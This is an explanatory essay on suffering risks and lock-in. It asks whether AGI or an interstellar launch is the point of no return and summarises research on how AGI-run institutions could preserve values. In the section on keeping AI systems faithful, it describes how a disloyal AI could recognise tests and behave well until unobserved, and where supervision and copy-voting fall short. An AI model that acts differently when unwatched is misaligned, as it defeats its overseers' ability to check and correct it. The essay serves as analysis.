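# Is AGI or interstellar launch the point of no return for suffering risks?

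## Suffering risks, lock-in and what counts as a point of no return

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of a future with vastly more suffering than all that has occurred on Earth. People who want to prevent such futures disagree about when it will be too late to do so. Some think that point comes when a civilization launches settlers or self-replicating machines towards other stars, because no central authority could correct what they do after that. Others think it comes earlier, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could let a government, a company or an AI system keep one set of values in force indefinitely.

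When the point of no return comes affects what people should do now to reduce suffering risks. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni discusses cluelessness, the worry that an action's far-off effects may depend on so many unforeseeable things that nobody can tell whether it helps. Part of the reply is that the world may enter "persistent states", which it would not leave for a very long time, if ever. Someone who wants to steer between two such states has to predict events only up to the point of entry. DiGiovanni also describes a second strategy, putting later generations in a better position to act, since they will know more about the danger. How to divide effort between the two strategies depends on when the world enters a persistent state. If nothing irreversible happens before an interstellar launch, and the launch is centuries away, it looks sensible to leave the hard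 questions to better-informed descendants. But if AGI settles the matter within a few decades, there may be no descendants with the power to act on their better answers.

Assuming the earliest date for the point of no return and holding everything back also has a downside. A philosophy paper, *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, treats settlement as both a possible source of s-risks and a protection against extinction, so delaying the launch needlessly would delay that protection.

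### What the terms cover

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gives the standard definition of an s-risk: the risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the future suffering that one should expect and that present action can affect. Comparing suffering with Earth's past sets a different threshold, and the gap between the two grows with the size of the civilization. The Sun gives off roughly two billion times the light that reaches Earth. If a civilization surrounded it with a Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors capturing much of its output) and used the power for habitats as full of wild animals as Earth is, those animals would live through more in a single year than Earth's animals have in their entire history. One badly run star system could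 therefore exceed the Earth-based threshold while ten billion others flourished. The Earth-based threshold is good enough for describing the kind of catastrophe at issue, but the relative threshold is the one to use when asking how much of the suffering still at stake a given event decides.

An s-risk also differs from an existential risk, which in Nick Bostrom's definition is the risk of an outcome that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, which hardly dents the civilization's potential, yet it is an enormous amount of misery and they count it as an s-risk. (Such suffering might come about as a side effect, by intent or through natural processes.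 The difference matters for timing but not for the definition.)

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It sets superintelligence aside because its argument doesn't seem to need it. The paper also allows that very stable institutions might become possible later than AGI, if they take further technical work, or earlier, if AI that is still well below human level in some areas is enough to build them.

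An interstellar launch here means the first departure of a craft that can found a settlement at another star, from which further craft can be sent out. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides such a trip into acceleration, surviving the voyage, deceleration and building a base of operations. A flyby probe attempts only the first two, so it does not count. An uncrewed craft does count if it can slow down, build from local material and send out more of its kind.

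Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that the launch is the moment to worry about. Most of the essay concerns dangers that could destroy a whole galactic civilization, such as self-replicating weapons, but Stone also wants any system of galactic government to prevent astronomical suffering. A commenter objected that superintelligence would be in charge long before an interstellar civilization existed. Stone replied that what matters is when such a civilization becomes inevitable, not when it exists, and that it may become inevitable with the first self-propagating mission.

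### Three accounts of irreversibility

Ord defines an existential catastrophe in terms of lock-in. Losing humanity's potential, Ord writes, "means getting locked into a bad set of futures": a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form and cannot recover. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and humanity may never get out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote the book's test for lock-in, which is whether key aspects of the civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". This account defines lock-in by what people could change if they tried.

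Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the phrase because it requires specifying whose ability counts, and over what options. That is awkward when some of the powerful parties were built to dislike certain changes. For example, an AI guardian of a constitution may be physically able to repeal it but have no inclination to do so. They instead propose defining lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. They give special attention to global value lock-in, where every powerful actor in a civilization ends up with values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside it.

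The paper's definition uses the uncertainty of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilizations like this one run their course, but who must still treat things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random. It doesn't use the uncertainty of people alive today because they might be confused about a matter long since settled. Calling an institution "50% likely to be very stable" then means that one should give even odds to such an observer being confident in its survival. The paper acknowledges that its definition can treat a rash ruler who imposes a first guess on everyone the same as a thoughtful society that has deliberated for ages and is unlikely to change its mind.

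Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls theirs the best available definition of lock-in but finds the term awkward because there is no clear threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it. He treats lock-in as a high degree of a broader phenomenon, which he calls persistent path-dependence. To qualify, an effect must be one that could easily not have occurred had history gone differently, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the civilization's lifespan, and that changes what one should think about the civilization's value even in the very distant future.

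The last condition makes a practical difference. A treaty that fixed the calendar of every future settlement forever would lock in a feature, but it wouldn't matter to anyone worried about suffering. Conversely, an event that permanently lowered the probability of mass suffering from 50% to 40% would leave almost as much uncertainty as before. It would be hard to call this lock-in, but the effect is persistent and valuable, and MacAskill's account includes it.

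### Testing the accounts

The accounts differ on whether three situations are irreversible in the relevant sense: a dictator who could change his mind but will not, a society that keeps changing within a narrow range, and a slow spacecraft that a faster one can still overtake.

| Case | Ord | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator who could relent but will not | Depends on whether the dictator's own ability counts | Yes, if an informed observer thinks a change of mind very unlikely | Yes |
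| Society changing within a narrow range | Depends on which aspect one calls key | Yes, for the range | Yes, if the range affects long-run value |
| Slow craft, still within reach | No | Depends on whether anyone is likely to go after it | Only if the effects would persist anyway |

Suppose a dictator rules the whole world, runs prisons full of suffering minds, and could close them tomorrow. If his ability to close them counts, the situation is not "almost impossible to change" and Ord's test is not met. If only his subjects' ability counts, the test is met. MacAskill thinks that rulers who could alter society but won't are among the central scenarios the term lock-in ought to capture. This seems right, because the ruler's ability to close the prisons makes no difference to the prisoners if he never uses it.

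The ability account works well for some kinds of lock-in. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* describes how a constitution can become impossible to amend even though neither its text nor any court forbids amendment. Political division is enough, because it leaves reformers truly unable to assemble the support that an amendment needs. The dictator, however, needs no coalition. Only his will stands in the way, so even if it is settled, it is natural to describe it by the probability that he will change his mind.

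Suppose an immortal ruler has a fixed chance of relenting each year. For him to have at least even odds of holding out for a million years, that chance must be below about one in 1.4 million. A ruler with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance would look immovable to everyone living under him, but would have only about a 37% chance of holding out for a thousand years. Ordinary human stubbornness, even in a ruler who never dies, therefore falls well short of lock-in on the timescales at issue. The claims about AGI are that technology could reduce the yearly chance to almost zero.

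MacAskill adds that a world dictatorship would be persistently path-dependent even if the dictator kept an open mind. He might later give up power or reflect at length on his values, but nobody could oblige him to listen to an opposing argument. Extensive reflection would therefore be less likely, and the probabilities of different futures would change permanently.

A society that changes within a narrow range is hard to classify for a different reason. MacAskill notes that a strict definition of lock-in, as a state that persists, would wrongly exclude boom-and-bust cycles. If total misery in each century is scored from 0 to 100, a civilization might swing between 40 and 60 forever. Every generation would see reforms and reversals, and people living there might believe their future was open. To apply Ord's wording, one has to decide whether the key aspect is the level in a given century,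 which keeps changing, or the range, which does not. The uncertainty definition works better here because the set of live possibilities has clearly shrunk, but it also depends on which feature is chosen. If the swings ran from 0 to 100, the level in any particular century would be as uncertain as ever, while the average over a million years would be almost fixed at 50.

For suffering risks, the feature to ask about is total future suffering. This choice is not arbitrary, because the total amount of suffering is what matters morally, and a good century does not undo a bad one. A society bound to alternate between very good and terrible periods has therefore already lost its chance of a future without terrible ones.

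Ord's account fits slow craft better. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take 400 years to reach a star four light-years away. A ship that left 300 years later at 10% of the speed of light would arrive 60 years before it. Stone, who otherwise argues for caution about any launch, concedes on these grounds that the first departure might not be the point of no return. An early mission would be slow, its settlers would probably not continue to the next star at full speed, and a later expedition could join them and invite them into a common system of government. Stone has doubts about this solution, partly because the settlers might refuse and a star system might be easy to defend, at least for a time. But it would be odd to say that nothing can be done while a faster ship remains an option.

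The uncertainty account gives a less natural answer here. If the hyper-informed observer is sure that nobody at home will ever bother to build the faster ship, then the settlement's future is as predictable as the dictator's prisons, and on this account the launch locked it in. That is correct as a forecast but poor guidance for people deciding whether to build the ship, since their own inaction makes the forecast come true. A definition based on probability treats "nobody can" and "nobody will" alike. This was an advantage in the dictator's case, because outsiders could not influence him anyway, but here it obscures what the people at home most need to know, which is that they could still build the ship.

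### Possible, under way, beyond correction

No single definition of "point of no return" seems adequate, because people use the term for lock-in becoming possible, lock-in happening, and the loss of all means of correction.

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that competently pursues almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. The paper says explicitly that its claims are about feasibility and mostly not about likelihood, and it allows that hardly anyone might want an institution whose goals its founders could never revise. A civilization could therefore have the technology for a very long time without using it.

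Lock-in itself is a further step, and it may not happen on any particular date. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a dominant actor need not make its position permanent at the outset. It could make itself secure for a few decades, use those decades to become secure for a few centuries, and decide only gradually what to preserve. MacAskill calls the self-sustaining version of this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government entrenches itself for 10 years, uses that time to arrange to hold power for another 20, then another 40, and so on.

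With doubling of this kind, seventeen rounds are enough to pass a million years, but every round has to succeed. If each round has a 90% chance of success, the regime gets through all seventeen about 17% of the time; at 99%, it does so about 84% of the time. For the regime to have any chance of lasting forever, its probability of failure must shrink quickly enough from round to round that the sum over all rounds is finite. Escape velocity therefore requires a ruler who keeps getting better at holding power, without limit. The main question is whether AGI would allow that, and historical regimes provide little evidence about it.

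MacAskill notes that, if lock-in is possible at all, the point of no return might come well before the technology for permanent control exists. He speculates that the founders of the United States may already have fixed some values for the very long run, if the country goes on to lead in AI and builds its constitutional ideas into whatever order follows. On this reading, lock-in can begin before it is technically possible to complete, in the sense that an early event makes a particular kind of later lock-in much more likely.

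A civilization can also lose central correction, the ability of one authority to observe what distant settlements do, decide that it is wrong, and make them stop. DiGiovanni warns that if space settlement begins before a civilization has done enough collective moral reflection, the distances between settlements could severely reduce their capacity to coordinate on s-risks or other moral priorities. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups send colonization waves in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This locks in the absence of coordination, but what the settlers will value and how much suffering they will cause may be as uncertain as before.

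Most combinations of the three are possible. In a world with AGI but no wish to use it for permanent rule, lock-in is possible but hasn't happened, and the means of correction remain. The dictator's world has lock-in, but he could still correct it by changing his mind. A thousand settlements that can't reach each other, and whose values drift over generations, have no common means of correction but also no value lock-in.

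People who see AGI as the point of no return claim that it will make lock-in possible and that lock-in may then happen, while those who point to interstellar launch claim that it will end the possibility of correction. Both claims could be true, so showing that one is true doesn't refute the other.

### Lock-in that protects

Lock-in can also be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent. A lasting ban on torture would be a welcome lock-in event by their definition. A civilization that never locks anything in is worrying from the standpoint of s-risks, because it faces some chance of catastrophe in every period, indefinitely.

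A ban has to define what it forbids, and the definition may be wrong. A rule against torture written for creatures with nerves might not cover a digital mind, and a guardian that enforced the original wording forever would preserve that mistake. One proposal is to make the ban resistant to all change except through a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would help with correcting the wording, but it would also give people who oppose the ban a way to remove it, and there is no obvious answer to how much change to allow.

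### Measuring how much an event decides

If irreversibility comes in degrees, it is better to ask how much an event decides than whether it is "the" point of no return. One measure is the share of the variance in future suffering that the event resolves. Variance is the average squared distance of an uncertain quantity from its mean, and it falls to zero when the outcome is certain. Write S for total future suffering and X for the way the event turns out. The share resolved is

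R = 1 − E[Var(S | X)] / Var(S)

where Var(S | X) is the variance left once X has happened and E stands for the average over all the ways it might happen. R is 0 for an event that settles nothing and 1 for an event that settles everything. MacAskill has used a measure of this kind for the value of the future as a whole (he expects its variance to fall by about a third this century), though not for suffering in particular.

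Suppose, for example, that total suffering will be either 0 or 100, with equal chance. The mean is 50 and each outcome is 50 away from it, so the variance is 50 squared, or 2,500. Suppose also that AGI's arrival has a 0.7 probability of revealing which outcome will happen and a 0.3 probability of leaving the odds unchanged. The expected remaining variance is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2,500 = 750, so AGI's arrival is expected to resolve 1,750 of the original 2,500, or 70%.

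Suppose a launch then reduces the expected variance from 750 to 250. The launch resolves two thirds of the remaining variance but only 20% of the original total, leaving 10% of that total for later events. It would then be true both that AGI decides most of the future and that the launch decides most of what is still undecided when it happens. Shares should therefore be compared from the same starting point, and the order of events affects how much is left for each to resolve.

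The word "reveals" is ambiguous, because an event can reduce uncertainty without deciding anything. A better telescope, for example, might show everyone what distant aliens are doing. We can exclude such cases by measuring the variance for the hyper-informed observer of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. This observer already knows everything that can be known at the time, so the variance falls only when events settle something.

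Variance also gives very heavy weight to extremes. Suppose the example had a 1% chance of suffering at 10,000 and otherwise, as before, an even chance of 0 or 100. An event that settled only whether the extreme case happens would resolve more than 99% of the variance, while one that settled only the choice between 0 and 100 would resolve about 0.25%. This weighting is arguably right for people concerned with s-risks, since they want to avoid the worst outcomes. But it makes any estimate of R depend mostly on guesses about the tail of the distribution, which is the part people know least about.

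A more serious limitation is that R does not record whether anyone can still intervene. In one hypothetical case, a well-governed civilization will cause no suffering if it stays at home. If it launches, it will lose control of its settlements, and suffering will be 0 or 100 with equal probability. If the chance of a launch is 50%, then before the decision there is a 25% chance of suffering at 100, and the variance is 1,875. Staying home reduces the variance to 0, while launching raises it to 2,500. The average of those is 1,250, so the decision resolves a third of the variance. Yet a launch makes the future less certain than it was before and leaves nobody able to put things right. Any comparison of AGI with a launch therefore needs to cover not only R but also who could still intervene afterwards and what that would take.

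## How AGI could keep one set of values in force for millions of years

No government in history has come close to the stability that a regime would need to last a million years. *AGI and Lock-in*, which first appeared in October 2022, a year before Forethought's edition, makes the case that AGI would put that kind of stability within reach. The argument has three premises, all of which assume that AGI exists:

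1. People could preserve detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AI systems that competently and faithfully pursue those values until something outside stops them, or until the values call for stopping.
3. With most of the great powers behind it and the means to defend itself, such an institution could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

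### A constitution with an AGI to enforce it

MacAskill imagines that, after AGI arrives, a single country, company, alliance or world government holds uncontested military power, and its leaders want a particular constitution to stay in force indefinitely. The constitution can be as long and complex as they like. They build an AGI that understands it and aims to enforce it, then give the AGI the means to do so. The AGI could run the country itself, or the leaders could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, stop anyone from violating it, and consult the AGI about disputes or unclear wording. Those robots would also have to find and stop anyone trying to build soldiers or police with other loyalties.

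The leaders also store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in many places, so that no single fire or attack can wipe it out. The AIs that handle daily enforcement keep learning and may change as a result, so the system periodically reloads the original AGI to check whether they still have the goals they started with. MacAskill compares this to a United States that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

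Once this system is running, the constitution stays in force even if its founders change their minds, unless they wrote in an amendment procedure that lets them change it. A dictator who runs prisons full of suffering minds, by contrast, can still close them if he relents. If the founders classed digital minds as property and later regretted it, then without such a procedure the robots would enforce the original rule against them too.

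The scheme doesn't need a world hegemon. MacAskill points out that one country could do the same within its borders, and the result would last if that country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also have an AGI enforce a treaty between them. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AIs obey the treaty, which would take much better methods for reading an AI's weights than exist now.

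### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves values badly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, whose authors still influence the world but did not record enough for anyone to work out what they would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, a simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would. If that technology is late in coming, an AGI built for the purpose would do. It could spend a long time going over borderline cases with an institution's founders, and keep a large amount of data about them from which to predict their views on cases nobody had thought of. The values could be almost anything: that all major decisions be democratic, that people revere a certain religion, that nobody use certain weapons. (A few sets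 of values don't qualify, such as those that object to being locked in.)

Stored data decays, because hardware fails and stray radiation flips bits. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each of n copies independently has a chance p of going bad before the next check, the chance that most of them are bad is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

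where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k copies fail. With p at 1%, the figures are:

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 3 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |

The fall is exponential because each extra pair of copies means that one more copy has to fail at the same time as the others. That multiplies the chance by p. The extra pair also increases the number of ways to pick the failing copies, but never by more than a factor of four. The net effect is to multiply the chance by at most about 4p, so with p at 1% every added pair makes a wrong majority at least 25 times less likely. (If p were above one half, copying would make things worse.)

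Over long periods, someone also has to repair the copies regularly, before errors pile up. If a stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, an unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years (about 365 billion days) without a flip. If each bit is instead stored five times, and any copies that disagree with the majority are reset once a day, the bit is lost only if at least three copies flip on the same day. For a petabyte (a million gigabytes), the chance of losing even one bit in a billion years is then about 1 in 10,000. With three copies, about two million bits would be lost. These figures assume that the hardware is in use and that someone replaces it as it wears out. A drive left in a vault would not benefit in the same way, because its copies would all age together.

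Repeating every bit wastes storage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the noisy-channel theorem, which implies that, for long enough messages and under certain assumptions, extra storage proportional to the message's length can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. The best codes now in use come close to the theoretical limit.

All of these methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every bit in it at once. So the institution also needs copies in distant places. Suppose it keeps five sites, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction on any given day, and rebuilds lost sites within a day. The chance of losing all five at once in a billion years is then about 0.04%. Since each site stores every bit five times, protecting one petabyte takes 25 petabytes of storage. This would be a serious burden for a civilization that treated all its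 data this way, but an institution might only need to do it for a few files, such as the minds that interpret its constitution.

An AGI also has to run, and an error in one step of a computation feeds into the next. John von Neumann worked on this problem in 1952. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes the scheme that grew out of his work. Several copies of a computation run side by side, and "majority gates" compare them at intervals and bring the error rate back down. The gates make mistakes too, so some error always remains in the individual copies. The scheme works only if each component's error rate is below a threshold.

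The cost is modest. Say a computation has w steps, and the hardware performs each step r times and passes on the most common result. The chance of a wrong majority at any one step is roughly e^(−cr), where c depends on the reliability of the hardware. The chance of a wrong majority anywhere in the computation is then at most about w · e^(−cr). Holding that at a fixed level δ requires

r = (1/c) · ln(w/δ)

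so the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of w. The total number of operations is w times r, which grows in proportion to w log w. With the 1% error rate from the table and a target of one in a million for the whole computation, a million steps need 15 repetitions each. A computation a billion billion times longer needs 41, if one ignores errors in the voting itself.

Von Neumann argued for this logarithmic overhead, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). His circuits used randomly chosen connections, which might be awkward to build at scale. But *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) gives a similar result for a grid of simple cells that respond only to their neighbours. In that design the number of repetitions grows with the square of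 the logarithm, which is still very small.

Error correction of this kind needs digital hardware. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that almost all AI systems already use discrete numbers, and that a digital machine can imitate an analogue one to any precision. They know of no credible reason why AGI would have to run on a quantum computer, for which error correction is less advanced.

### Keeping AI systems faithful to the stored values

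Error correction guarantees that a program runs as written, but it does not stop an AI from changing its goals as a result of correctly processing new information. An AI that acts in the world has to process a great deal of it.

Before that problem arises, the founders need an AI that starts out with the intended goals. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AI would need to be only human-level, and it could be slower and more expensive than unaligned AI because a dominant institution could forbid the competition. Its values also need not match the founders' exactly. A group might rather hand its ideals imperfectly to an AI that never has to pass them on than pass them down through a thousand generations, losing something each time.

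If alignment fails altogether, the authors expect that misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world. Failure would therefore not leave humans in control of an open future, and suffering risks would depend on values nobody had chosen.

Whether an aligned AGI would drift depends partly on how it is built. If its goals sat in a separate file that learning never touched, protecting the file would be enough. But human values seem to consist of many intuitions, habits and rules of thumb mixed in with everything else people know, and an AGI's might be similar. Goals also depend on concepts. An AI with the goal of protecting persons could go wrong if its concept of a person shifted, even if the goal stayed the same. The paper therefore assumes that individual systems may sometimes drift, and examines how an institution could keep its values anyway.

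One way to keep an institution's values from changing is to reset its AIs often. Most jobs don't need years of memory, so the institution can return the AIs that do them to a well-tested state before they have learned much. For difficult judgments, it can start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to know. How the copy learns the facts may sway its answer, so the institution can start several copies, brief each in a different order, and let them argue. If their answers depend on the order, and the copies agree that it shouldn't matter, their answers may be unreliable.

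Some work requires long experience, and one proposal is to have copies of the AI with less exposure supervise it. If a researcher AI spends years on one problem, copies that have spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new insight or design. They might not be able to judge whether every step was the best one, but they could still block a catastrophic one. However, leaving out part of the reasoning can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so supervisors who rely on summaries might veto too much. The proposed remedy is either a strict standard for what counts as a faithful summary or a very high bar for deciding that the better-informed AI must be wrong.

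The institution can also keep testing its systems in simulations, especially simulations of crises. A disloyal AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The testers would normally be at least as capable as the system under test, which helps them to spot flaws that would give the test away, but they can't produce every possible input. A disloyal AI could, for example, wait until it saw the prime factors of some enormous number that nobody can yet factor. It could check that the factors were correct, and it would know that the testers could not have produced them. The institution could respond by supervising a system whenever it meets such an input. It could also try to read the system's goals directly from its internal workings, or alter its beliefs so that it was certain it was not being tested. Humans are far from being able to do either reliably. The authors think it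 more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually develop AGI that is transparent enough for these methods to work.

Majority voting can remove drift that is effectively random. Suppose nine AI judges each have an independent 10% chance of having drifted. The chance that most of them have is about 0.09%. But if the judges are all copies of one mind, they share its blind spots. Suppose this adds a 1% chance that some argument misleads all of them in the same way. The chance of a bad verdict is then about 1.1%, and adding judges cannot bring it below 1%. For example, an institution founded to prevent suffering might come across a clever but mistaken argument that some very useful kind of digital mind feels nothing. Every copy could find the argument convincing, including fresh ones called in to check. This seems to be the weakest point of the whole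 scheme. Briefing copies differently helps only if the flaw shows up under some briefings and not others.

A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid dangerous arguments by refusing to think about them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how it could settle for a mediocre but safe decision whenever thinking about a question might change its AI systems' values, and train simple AIs to recognise and block arguments that had caused trouble before. It could stop all philosophy and, in the extreme case, technological and social change as well, so that nothing happened that its founders had not already considered. If it stopped technological change too early, it might lack the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

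This fallback makes stability look much more achievable, but it is worrying for anyone concerned about suffering, because an institution that forbids moral inquiry can't find out that it is doing something terrible. The paper also raises the possibility that institutions that continue moral inquiry will all end up behaving in much the same way, for instance if there are moral truths that careful inquiry tends to uncover. In that case, its claim that a wide variety of values could last would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions.

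The methods might also cause suffering themselves. To show how much testing could reveal about a mind, the paper describes a hypothetical digital copy of a human. Examiners hold thousands of separate conversations with it, some under great stress and some under drugs, and leave some copies in artificial environments for years. The paper acknowledges that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems with human minds, and that AI systems could matter morally too. It adds that what harms an AI may be very different from what harms a person, and that it might be possible to design systems that these procedures don't hurt. Unscrupulous founders would have little reason to do so, though, and the testing would continue for as long as the institution did.

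### Preventing disruption

An institution that stays faithful to its values still has to survive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider one that has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a while, and aims to keep it.

Natural disasters seem manageable. An institution that stored copies of its software and data, along with the resources to rebuild, in every part of the world could recover from anything short of a global catastrophe. Natural catastrophes of that size are rare, and they threaten civilization mainly by blocking sunlight with dust for a few years. An AI civilization with energy sources that don't depend on the Sun could keep running during that time. The Sun's expansion will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, so the institution would need to move elsewhere before then.

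Human and AI opponents are more dangerous, but a dominant institution could manufacture loyal AIs until they far outnumbered everyone else, and would have the resources to monitor potential threats. The authors think this surveillance could be fairly narrow, since it would only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle space the institution doesn't control. So even a regime that had solved every problem of storage and fidelity would still have to control who launches to the stars. If its AIs could stay loyal only by avoiding certain arguments, it might also have to police ideas.

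These measures affect what has made states change in the past, including succession. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. How much this matters is unclear. The economist Bryan Caplan considers it by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. AGI systems don't age, and copies protect them from accident and assassination. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

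In a democracy, values change as one generation replaces another. MacAskill notes that people who can design their successors, whether AIs or children, could also prevent this change. He thinks the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably support the regime, because its rulers would have designed them to. The regime would then not need to spy on them.

A coup needs soldiers or officials to take part or allow it, so a government that relies on aligned AI for all its essential work doesn't face that danger. A popular uprising succeeds against a loyal army only if the army isn't too strong, so it can't overthrow a government that is far more powerful than its population. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), adds that past rulers never really controlled their societies because they couldn't see most of what went on in them, whereas whoever ran the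 server for a society of digital people could see and change everything. He imagines virtual worlds that reset themselves whenever some key feature changes, and regards lock-in as frightening by default.

New technology has often shifted values too. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. MacAskill expects such upheavals to end at technological maturity, when a civilization has discovered nearly everything it can. They might stop mattering earlier for a dominant institution. An invention that favours one set of values can decide a contest between roughly equal sides, but it is hard to think of one that would let a powerless faction defeat an institution with unlimited loyal AIs.

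Storing values well and keeping AIs loyal would not prevent foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. The Aztec Empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. Outsiders can also cause change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman deal with this problem by assuming that most of the world's powers have joined a single institution, and argue only that such an institution would be feasible if enough of them wanted it.

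Karnofsky likewise thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. It could end if the first developer of advanced AI used a lead of a few months to make the equivalent of several centuries of progress, or if the major powers divided up space among themselves and kept to the agreement. Competition could also continue indefinitely, but he thinks the long-run outcome might still be partly predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings would tend to take over. Change of that kind would offer little hope that later generations will reduce suffering.

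### How sure the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and about protection from disruption solid. They are less certain that AI systems could be made faithful and kept that way. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift. This difference in confidence seems justified. The mathematics of error correction is well established and its assumptions are easy to check, whereas the methods for preventing drift rely on one AI judging another, and nobody has tried them over long periods. The argument about protection, however, is solid only for an institution that is already dominant.

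They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization that didn't mind stagnating could do so without much new technology or new thinking. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel and bring more chances to encounter something unforeseen. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible.

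*AGI and Lock-in* lists three exceptions. First, aliens might be stronger than an institution from Earth when they first meet, though the paper cites models on which this is probably billions of years away. A meeting would be disruptive only if it is possible to conquer or destroy territory that someone already holds. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should leave each small group of galaxies out of reach of all the others, so an institution that controlled one by then would never meet outsiders again. Second, accessible resources will eventually run out, as the second law of thermodynamics implies. Third, some physical event might disrupt the entire universe, although standard cosmology doesn't predict one.

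A regime could also end because its own values no longer favour keeping it. *Until the stars burn out*, a later essay on how long lock-in by an AGI would last, points out that an AI which maintains some state of affairs only as a means to another goal should become more willing to end it as it gets smarter and finds better means. The essay compares this to factory farming, which may end because technology makes it unnecessary. This is a reason for hope about suffering that arises as a by-product, but not about suffering that an AI values for its own sake. The essay adds that even a lock-in of 100 billion years would last longer than the universe has existed so far.

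All these estimates concern what is feasible, not how likely it is. They assume that the great powers have already agreed on an institution, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider reaching that agreement a much bigger obstacle than paying for the institution.

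## Whether the arrival of AGI fixes values by itself

AGI could make lock-in feasible without causing it. On the route described so far, some group would have to gain dominance, want its values to be permanent, build AI systems that keep those values, and stop competitors from eroding them. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%. But that figure covers only this route. Values might also become locked in through a treaty between rivals, without anyone planning it, or under AI systems that humans had failed to align.

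### Whether anyone would choose it

People may not want to make their values permanent if they must give up too much to do it. An institution that protected its values by avoiding most new ideas might lose nearly everything its founders hoped to gain. If the only workable method wasted 99% of the future's value, few people would use it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a society with AGI could be rich enough to afford a great deal of stability. People who want a comfortable life gain less and less from each extra unit of wealth, so once everyone on Earth is very well off, they may hardly notice heavy spending on enforcement. Other people will still want more resources, however much they have. If they also care about the distant future as much as the present, their main concern will be making sure that resources in space, where most resources lie, are put to the right use.

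People other than tyrants also want stability. Libertarians might want a lasting guarantee that nobody interferes with individual freedom. People who have no idea what the future should look like might still want to protect the conditions under which their descendants will decide. Almost everyone would like to ensure that some events never happen even once, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilization.

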